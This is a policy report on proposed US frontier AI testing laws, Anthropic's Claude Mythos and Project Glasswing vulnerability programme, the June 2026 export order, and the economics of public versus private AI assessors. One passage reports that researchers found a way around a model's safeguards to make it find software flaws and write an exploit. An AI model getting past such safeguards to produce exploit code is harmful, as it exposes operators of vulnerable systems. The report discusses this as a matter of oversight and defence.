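Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would give the NSA access to models before release. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December they had turned it into a discussion draft, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rated the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills.

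Thune, Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September, but had not published any text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised what Reuters had learned about it. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | What triggers an assessment | Assessor | Deadline | Power over release | Penalty |
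|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release of one of the most capable models | CAISI | A date set by law, after which the developer may release anyway | None; CAISI recommends safeguards | Unspecified |
| Anthropic's framework | Regular reviews of large developers | Independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | Reviews start within six months of the law | Options to block new models and, in extreme cases, restrict existing ones | Grows with global revenue and repeated violations |
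| Warner's July bill | Release of a model that could pose a serious national risk | NSA | Access at least 21 days before release | None if the model does badly | At least $100,000 a day for failing to give access |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Use inside the company or release | Government evaluators inside the company | Before use or release | Commerce Secretary can block release | Civil penalties |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Release of a model with the most advanced capabilities | Disputed | Not public | Government can block some models; the developer can challenge this in court | Not public |

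#### Testing without a veto

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them, but could release the model against CAISI's advice. OpenAI wants elected governments to set the rules, but doesn't want one agency to act as a gatekeeper. The plan would give developers less reason to weaken the tests, since a bad result couldn't block a release.

Khan (2026), in a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this arrangement closer to advice than to a mandatory check. Khan thinks that publicity and lawsuits could be enough for many risks, but points out that paying damages after a catastrophe doesn't undo it. In the error example, the developer would hold back a failed model only if it expected a dangerous one to cost it more than $200m/8.3% = $2.4bn. A published warning would therefore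 have to raise that expected cost almost fivefold from $500m, which it might do if courts treated ignoring CAISI as reckless.

The deadline is the weakest part of the plan. If CAISI lacked the staff or computers to finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan notes that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which would protect developers from endless delay without automatically allowing an untested model to be released.

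OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place. Khan warns that if Congress overrode SB 53 before CAISI had working tests and enough staff, developers would have fewer duties than they do now.

#### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's framework deals more directly with the temptation to weaken a test. It would let an agency act if an evaluator had too little time or access, or wasn't independent or qualified enough. A developer would then gain little by withholding access, because that could itself lead to a ban on releasing further models.

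The framework also offers ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a penalty, with faster procedures for imminent dangers. Another option would let it act only on a procedural failure or on a developer's or evaluator's finding of significant risk, not on its own judgement of a model's risk. This second option would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but would also make a lenient evaluator very valuable to a developer. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high.

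A draft bill that Anthropic gave lawmakers in confidence is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the framework.

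The word "imminent" could make this power hard to use. A failed model in the error example has an 8% chance of causing $10bn of harm. Society gains by stopping such models, but a court might not consider the harm imminent when it will probably never happen. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

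#### The bills in Congress

Warner's July bill would give the NSA unusually good access, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). In the earlier example of a flaw that takes 20 days on average to find, the NSA would have a 35% chance of missing the flaw if it had 21 days. A later Warner bill would require access 45 days before release, which would reduce the chance of missing it to 11%.

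The July bill has weak penalties. A developer that refused access would first get seven days to withdraw the model and let the NSA examine it. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The minimum would come to $36.5m a year, less than a fifth of the $200m the model in the example earns, though a court could impose a larger fine. The wording also seems to make the fine depend on whether the developer has obtained security guidance from the NSA, although the bill calls that guidance voluntary.

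The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and have them test models before internal use as well as before release. Their presence should make it harder for a developer to choose the test conditions. Testing before internal use would also cover harm that a model causes before release, such as helping to build a more dangerous successor. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The bill therefore combines regulation with liability, as Shavell recommended.

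Most of these rules would take effect only after 18 months. A developer that releases a model every two months could put out nine in that time. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get an emergency power to halt dangerous models, but might have few test results to base a decision on.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further on the burden of proof by requiring approval before any advanced model is released, although private verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

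The Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Their draft would override state laws. They had not agreed on who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz wanted a role for independent judges.

### Do strict rules protect the leading developers?

Critics often suspect that large companies ask for regulation because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier models to be tested like cars, aircraft and drugs, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

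The suspicion has a sound economic basis. A $30m test costs 0.3% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10bn a year, but 6% for one that takes in $500m. A power that applies mainly to new models can also protect those already on sale. If officials delay a newcomer's model for three months, its established rivals can sign up customers in the meantime.

Anthropic would apply its proposed rules only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research and development. Small startups would be exempt, and a developer spending $1bn a year could probably afford a $30m test. OpenAI also wants to limit compulsory testing to the most capable systems and says the law shouldn't lock in "today's industry structure".

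Khan replies that OpenAI asserts this protection without explaining how it would work. A startup would still face the cost of audits and tests once it reached the frontier, and OpenAI doesn't specify where the threshold would be or who would pay. Anthropic gives a threshold, but its rules could still burden a company just above it.

Hashim has almost the opposite complaint about Anthropic, that its draft bill is too weak and puts the company's business interests ahead of safety. Both complaints could be right about the same law. If it required expensive paperwork but made it almost impossible to block a model, it would hurt newcomers without restraining the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on newcomers by funding tests through a levy proportional to revenue. With a 0.3% levy, a developer with $500m in revenue would pay $1.5m a year instead of $30m for each test.

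## Who controls models that can attack critical infrastructure

A developer that tests a model's hacking ability also learns about flaws in other people's software, because one way to find out whether a model can discover unknown flaws is to let it look for some. In early 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview this way and learned of thousands of flaws in software it didn't own. It then had to decide whom to tell, who could use the model, and when.

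### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so a developer could create such a model without intending to build a hacking tool.

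Anthropic withheld the model from general release until it had better safeguards against misuse. Instead, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, under Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100m of free use and set a price for use after that. It asked partners to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and gave $4m to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

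In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had tested one version of its Firefox browser with the model and fixed 271 flaws, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

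The White House also wanted a say in who got access. In late April it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of discussions with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were based in more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

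A week later, Anthropic released a version to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passed certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners.

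### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

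The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

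On 26 June, in a letter seen by Bloomberg, the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic restored access for some American organisations, but its foreign partners had to wait while it continued to negotiate. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers at first.

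In October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with a programme that has three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### How early access gives a developer bargaining power

A developer with the only model that can attack critical infrastructure can decide which organisations get to use it first to look for flaws in their own systems. It can also decide when to report the flaws it finds itself, and when to release the model to everyone else. Early access is valuable because attackers will probably get a similar model eventually, and an organisation that starts early can finish its repairs before then.

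Suppose a water company needs four months with a developer's model to find and repair the flaws in its systems. In nine months, attackers will have a similar model, and the company will be able to buy one elsewhere. From then on, each month with the flaws unrepaired will cost the company an average of $5m. If it gets access now, it will finish in time, but if it has to wait nine months, it will be exposed for four months, at a cost of $20m. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as $20m for early access. It could offer the developer money, a long contract for its other products, or support for its position on a new law.

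The developer has less power if a similar model will be available in one month. Early access would then give the water company only a month's head start, worth $5m.

Early access can also affect competition between operators. JPMorganChase could search its systems with Mythos Preview in April, while a bank outside the programme had to use weaker models. If customers moved their money to the bank they thought was safer, Anthropic would have helped one bank at the expense of another, even if it chose its partners purely for security reasons.

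No one has shown that Anthropic used its position to extract favours. Its published terms were generous, since partners could use the model for free and were expected to use it on their own defences. But a less scrupulous developer could ask for much more, and an operator that had accepted harsh terms to protect itself might not want to complain publicly.

### A government that needed a company it had blacklisted

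Governments also want early access to these models, to protect their own systems and to learn what an enemy might soon be able to do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how this can complicate a government's dealings with a developer.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software (The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026). Contract talks broke down, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Yet by mid-April the White House was discussing how to use Mythos Preview inside the federal government (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Later that month, officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

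So Mythos probably gave Anthropic some bargaining power, although the government may have had other reasons to soften its position. But the company could not count on that power for long. The June order cut off two of its newest products within hours, weeks after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to give it expanded early access to future models, staff to help with tests and significant computing power. Some of these commitments built on earlier cooperation, so they weren't all concessions. But a company that has just lost access to its customers cannot easily refuse such requests.

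### What limits a developer's power

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at its Critical level for cyberattack, in September, five months after Anthropic announced Glasswing. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that cheaper models were improving too. Competition gives operators a choice of supplier, but it also makes attackers more likely to find a supplier. A water company that hasn't repaired its systems may therefore be in greater danger, even if it depends less on Anthropic.

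Disclosing flaws to software makers is a safer way to limit the AI developer's power. Once a maker knows about a flaw, it can repair the software for all its customers, so the developer has much less to bargain with. By a convention that Anthropic follows, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker and waits 90 days before publishing it, or around 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner.

But the 90 days matter only for flaws that the developer reports. With 827 confirmed flaws waiting in May, Anthropic had to choose which maintainers to tell first. It could reasonably have started with the most dangerous flaws or the most widely used software, but outsiders couldn't check the order. For some unrepaired flaws, Anthropic had published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document without revealing its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone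 can check that it matches the hash and see how long the company knew about the flaw. Hashing every confirmed flaw would make it easier to spot a developer that delayed a report to help a partner or punish a rival.

Partners that search their own code also learn about flaws without waiting for Anthropic to report them. Anthropic still chooses the partners, but it doesn't control everything they find.

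The June order showed that the law can limit a developer's power too, but the order was crude because export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it could have kept selling both models to Americans, including criminals.

### Should the government decide?

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued in April that a private company should not have decided alone whether to release Mythos. Anthropic withheld the model, but another company might have released it, and no regulator could have overruled either choice. The article proposed licensing the largest training runs and letting regulators test a model and pause its release if it crossed a defined danger threshold. It compared this to stress tests for banks.

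The Commerce Department intervened a little over nine weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so the claim that no government could have stopped the company was too strong. The intervention strengthens the argument for a proper legal process, because officials could already stop a model without publishing a standard or giving reasons. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

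But a power to pause a release doesn't settle who gets early access, and it could make the problem worse. In the water company example, if a government delayed the model's release by three months, the developer would be the only supplier for three more months. If the pause didn't stop rivals or foreign developers, attackers might get a similar model as soon as they would have without the pause. A law that allows a pause would work better if it also required the developer to help defenders in the meantime, for example by searching widely used software for flaws and reporting them by a deadline.

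Others worry more about the government's power than the developer's. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies they consider uncooperative. It points out that the order creating the review came soon after the Pentagon dispute. The June letter's lack of detail and the August ruling that the administration had acted unlawfully against Anthropic make this worry harder to dismiss.

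The evidence about the motive for the export controls is mixed. Amazon had reported a real way around the safeguards, and officials lifted the controls after 18 days. They also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, to limit GPT-5.6. All of this is consistent with simple caution. But *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, so other developers couldn't learn from the case how to avoid the same treatment.

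The Stimson Center favours repairing systems over restricting models, since one researcher it cites estimates that openly available models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, a model like Mythos Preview could become openly available between October 2026 and January 2027. Restrictions can't protect a system for much longer than that, but they can provide time for repairs. The centre accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Only 75 of 530 reported flaws had been fixed by late May, so releasing the model without safeguards in April would have given attackers a large advantage.

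### To whom Anthropic and the government answer

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives ordinary shareholders almost no power, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

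This arrangement could help Anthropic hold back a dangerous model, because shareholders who wanted the revenue couldn't outvote the founders or replace most of the board. But other shareholders could do equally little if the founders released a dangerous model or kept a hospital out of an access programme, and the hospital would have no vote. The trust has no end date, but Anthropic's rules allow the trust's powers to be amended, so its independence isn't guaranteed.

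The government answers to voters and courts, which is a major advantage. Under Executive Order 14409, officials and a developer can together choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a covered frontier model. But the order doesn't require officials to publish the partners' names, which makes the choice hard for voters to judge. The Federation of American Scientists also found no public criteria for choosing partners, so a power company that is turned down can't tell whether it failed a security check, seemed unimportant or was rejected for political reasons.

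Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where officials use some combination of published criteria, public comments and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine.

The government would also gain some of the developer's advantage. It can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners do, and could find flaws in their systems in that time. The NSA, which helps run the process, might want to keep some of those flaws secret and use them for spying. An operator could therefore be no better off if officials, rather than Anthropic, learned about its flaws first. It would need a rule setting how soon officials had to tell it about them.

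### Publishing the criteria for access

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function. They might cover how many people depend on its systems, how quickly it can repair them, and whether it can keep the model from being stolen.

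The distribution of COVID-19 vaccines is a precedent. When doses were scarce in December 2020, a US advisory committee publicly recommended that health workers and residents of long-term care homes get them first. People who had to wait could see why and argue that the order was wrong.

An official could publish the criteria without naming every partner. A full list of names could help criminals choose targets, and Just Security noted reports in April that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos. The official could instead publish the number of partners in each industry and privately give each rejected applicant a reason. Letting applicants appeal to someone outside the selecting agencies would further guard against favouritism.

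Criteria could still favour large organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners in its June expansion could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people an attack could affect is a sensible basis for choosing the first partners. A company that supplies software to thousands of hospitals might qualify on that basis, but no rural hospital would qualify by itself.

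### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws, confirms them, decides which to repair first and helps distribute the repairs. Industry participation in it is voluntary. The order sets up the review of models separately, although the Stimson Center describes the clearinghouse as a body that screens models. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse was operating under the name Gold Eagle and had begun to receive reports.

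The clearinghouse could reduce duplicated work. If three developers search the same 1,000 projects and find the same flaws, volunteers will get three reports of each. Getting one confirmed report instead would leave them more time to fix the flaw. The clearinghouse would also weaken a developer's control over when a flaw is reported, because a second developer that found the same flaw could report it without the first's consent.

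Gold Eagle would do less about the shortage of people to write and install repairs. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, although they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. An opinion article in CyberScoop warned that it might become a committee that collects information and stalls when the work gets difficult.

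Companies may also hesitate to share what they find. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the scheme's success depends on companies' trust. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be useful to a foreign spy, and the order gives the NSA a role in setting up the clearinghouse. After WannaCry, a company might reasonably ask for a written promise that nobody will use its reports for attacks. The government could also publish how many flaws it receives each month and how long repairs take, without describing the flaws.

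The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes a state-run clearinghouse, partly because it could give officials more access to companies' secrets and let industry capture its regulators. It prefers the existing system, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it directly to the maker, and considers Glasswing a good example. Direct reporting is quick and has worked for years, but Glasswing was less decentralised than this suggests, because one company, Anthropic, chose who could use the model. Anthropic's April announcement suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for the work. Such a body could do the clearinghouse's job without giving the NSA or any one developer control of the list of flaws.

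### Rural hospitals and local utilities

The order directs the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, to help small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It provides no new money for this.

Protecting small operators by giving each one a model would be expensive. Suppose one thorough search for software flaws uses 400 million tokens (fragments of text) of input and 40 million of output. At the Glasswing prices of $25 and $125 per million, it would cost $10,000 + $5,000 = $15,000. Running one for each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States would cost $750m. Many of these systems would be searching the same products, and a small utility often has neither the source code nor anyone who could repair it.

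If those utilities used 200 different products between them, searching each product once would cost only $3m. So it makes more sense to give early access to the companies that make the products, as Anthropic did when it included software suppliers in its June expansion. The government could pay for searches of products whose makers have gone out of business or won't cooperate.

The utilities would still have to install the repairs. If each needed one technician's visit at $2,000, the visits would cost $100m for all 50,000 utilities, more than 30 times as much as the searches. Some utilities would also need to replace equipment too old to repair. A small utility may therefore get more protection from a technician than from access to the most capable model.

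CISA is the obvious agency to organise this, but it may not have the resources or influence. The Stimson Center reports that the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700m for 2027. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency had no visible role in the president's new AI task force.

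## Which assessment tasks suit government and which suit private firms

Governments hire private firms to collect rubbish and build weapons, but run armies and embassies themselves. The economic theory behind such choices also applies to AI testing, because it explains what goes wrong when a contract can't fully describe good work.

### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service with its own employees and when it should hire a contractor. The choice matters only because real contracts don't describe everything the government wants. Whoever controls the facility, such as the contractor in a private prison or the government in a public one, decides what to do about anything the contract leaves out.

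In the model, the person running the service can work on cost cuts and improvements. A cost cut saves an amount c but lowers quality by b without breaking the contract. An improvement is worth β after its costs. A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving. To get paid for an improvement, it must negotiate with the government, and the model assumes they split the gain equally.

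A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the employee bargains with the government over the net gain from each. The employee gets less than half of that gain if the government could carry out the idea with someone else. In the model, λ is the share of the gain, between 0 and 1, that the government would lose without the employee.

The table shows how much of each dollar at stake counts in the decision.

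| | Money saved (c) | Quality lost (b) | Improvements (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contractor | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Public employee | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

A contractor therefore cuts costs too much and innovates too little. A public employee does too little of both, and innovates less than a contractor unless λ is 1.

Suppose a government pays a fixed fee for a test of an AI model. With $100,000 of effort, the person in charge could reorganise the work to use fewer specialists, which would save $1m but make the test worth $950,000 less to the public. After counting the effort, society would lose $50,000. A contractor would gain $900,000, so it would make the change. A public employee with λ = ½ would get only $12,500, a quarter of the $50,000 difference between the saving and the damage, so the effort wouldn't be worthwhile.

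Suppose a new test method would be worth $1m and take $400,000 of effort to develop. The contractor would develop it because they would get $500,000 for it, but the employee wouldn't because they would get only $250,000.

Contractors are the better choice if cutting costs does little damage to quality, or if costs can't be cut much and public employees have weak incentives. Public employees are better if the damage to quality is nearly as large as the saving, and either innovation matters little or they have almost as much reason to innovate as a contractor. In the model, contractors are always cheaper, but their quality can be higher or lower.

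Hart and colleagues favoured contractors for rubbish collection, where cutting costs does little damage, and for weapons, where a government can specify how well the product must perform. They favoured public employees for high-security prisons. One of their examples is a New Jersey detention centre run by a private company, ESMOR, which had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR could still hire former warehouse guards. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract's rules on training, and the immigration service had not done all it could to enforce them.

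### Paying for effort in AI tests

The effort spent drawing out a model's full abilities is the hardest part of an AI test to specify in a contract. Suppose a model can complete a difficult cyberattack in 2% of attempts. An assessor that tries 10 times has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and one that tries 100 times has an 87% chance. Both can truthfully report that they tested for the attack. A contract could require 100 attempts, but it couldn't easily require testers to write clever prompts or follow up strange results.

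*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to use techniques such as prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training) and software tools to avoid underestimating its models. The promise doesn't specify how much effort to put in, so a tester could keep it by trying each technique once.

Other aspects of quality, such as assessors' access to the model, are easier to specify. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. At the lowest, assessors can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they get minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and get comprehensive information. A contract could name one of these levels and the number of weeks of access.

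Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. AI testing could easily break this assumption. In the earlier release example, 1% of models are dangerous and stopping one is worth $9.8bn to society. If cutting $1m from a test made it miss another 10% of dangerous models, society would lose 0.1% × $9.8bn = $9.8m on average. The risk of such losses strengthens the case for public employees, who would need permission to make the cut.

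But new methods also matter a great deal in AI testing, which favours contractors. When both cost-cutting and innovation matter this much, it is unclear from the model which provider is better. Hart and colleagues found the same problem with schools, and thought competition could solve it because parents can judge a school and move their children. They were less hopeful about hospitals, since patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. AI testing is more like the hospital case, because a clean report from a careless assessor looks much like one from a careful one.

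A government could instead hire an assessor that can't profit from saving effort, such as a nonprofit with no shareholders. It could also pay for testing by the hour rather than pay a fixed fee. American hospitals similarly used to charge for their costs plus a margin, which Hart and colleagues say proved extremely expensive. But overspending is a smaller worry when a missed danger could cause $10bn of harm.

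This assumes that the government is the buyer and wants a thorough test. A developer that hires its own assessor may not want one, as with bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings.

A contractor can also charge heavily for extra work if officials learn of a new threat halfway through an assessment and want to test for it. Hart and colleagues use this argument to explain why governments don't contract out foreign policy. They add that a government can dismiss a general it merely suspects of treason, but would have to wait for a private army to break its contract before acting. The same concern applies to any assessor that holds secret weapons data or a copy of a dangerous model that lacks safeguards.

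### What governments do in other industries

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine existing audit systems, eight American and one European. For each system, they recorded who developed the method, who collected the evidence and who judged it. They also rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven conditions: the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying claims, the sensitivity of the information, the rarity of the skills, public concern, and how far a few firms dominate the market.

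| What the audit covers | Average rating | Steps involving the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 3 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.4 | 3 |
| Medical software | 2.3 | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | 1 |
| Ratings of financial securities | 1.5 | 1 |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | 1 |
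| Radio devices | 1.4 | 1 |
| Advanced AI, as of 2024 | 1.7 to 2.9 | Not settled |

Stein and colleagues derived a three-step decision procedure from these cases. A government first asks how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify what the company says. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one. The government then asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Private auditors become more useful as the number of audits grows. Finally, the government picks the type of auditor that fits both answers.

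For AI, Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks that need sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could review companies' governance and security and run standard benchmarks, with public bodies overseeing and reviewing their work. In several of the industries, regulators learned enough from their access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over work the regulators had done themselves.

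Stein and colleagues estimated the necessary staff by scaling other regulators' staff to an American AI industry with $25bn in revenue. The ratio for aviation implied 600 to 900 people, for medical devices 100 to 200, and for nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They also asked 11 experts how many people it would take to audit one model within one to three years if the risks proved serious. The experts estimated that running standard benchmarks would occupy one to three people for a week. Having experts attack the model would occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, and so would testing it with extra tools and access to its internals.

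Stein and colleagues call these estimates rough. The nuclear figure comes from scaling up a team of about 40 people more than thirtyfold. Because the estimates scale with revenue, the required staff would double if the industry's sales doubled, even if it released no more models. The ratings are rough too. Public concern, for instance, is measured by counting Google News results, and the rating for harm from medical software comes from a British government estimate for accidents involving dangerous goods.

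The case studies also describe who does the work in each industry without assessing whether the arrangement is effective. Aviation counts as an industry with heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The framework's range for AI runs from just above financial ratings to above nuclear cybersecurity, so its result depends largely on how dangerous one already thinks AI is.

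Some assumptions in this early framework have become dated since 2024. Stein and colleagues revised the paper in August 2025 and retitled it *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (AISIs are AI safety institutes, such as UK AISI). They treated public bodies as the most independent auditors before the White House became closely involved in CAISI's work. They also expected most governance audits to reveal little that could harm the public, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of its research, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. METR's employee-like access also shows that a private body can do some of the deep investigation that they would give mainly to governments.

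### Five developers and several assessors

Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan, CAISI would both test models and certify private assessors. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, questioned the need to build a private assessment industry. The US government already uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to handle. By contrast, Khan argued, there are only about five leading American AI developers, so government testing could be faster to set up and more independent than private testing. But Khan accepted that a mix of public and private testing would be reasonable, since the work could grow as developers make more versions of their models and use more of them internally.

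The experts estimate that expert attacks and tests with access to a model's internals would together take 20 to 200 person-months per model. If five developers each release a model every two months, testing all 30 models a year would require 50 to 500 full-time staff. CAISI's current $10m budget would pay for about 40. Khan says a draft House bill implied about $100m a year, which would pay for 400 if the agency spent nothing on computing. Government testing is therefore feasible because there are few developers, but not on CAISI's present budget.

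A single public tester would also avoid some duplication, because each extra assessor needs its own test systems, and perhaps security clearances, and takes up the time of the developer's engineers. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed only six outside evaluators. It argued that there were too few, that they were too alike, and that their effort was poorly allocated, and it proposed an international body to coordinate them.

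The case for having several assessors is that they make different mistakes. Suppose each assessor misses 30% of dangerous models, and a model has to satisfy all of them. The table shows how many dangerous models they all miss if their errors are independent, and how many if half of each assessor's misses come from a shared blind spot.

| Number of assessors | Missed, independent errors | Missed, half of errors shared |
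|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |

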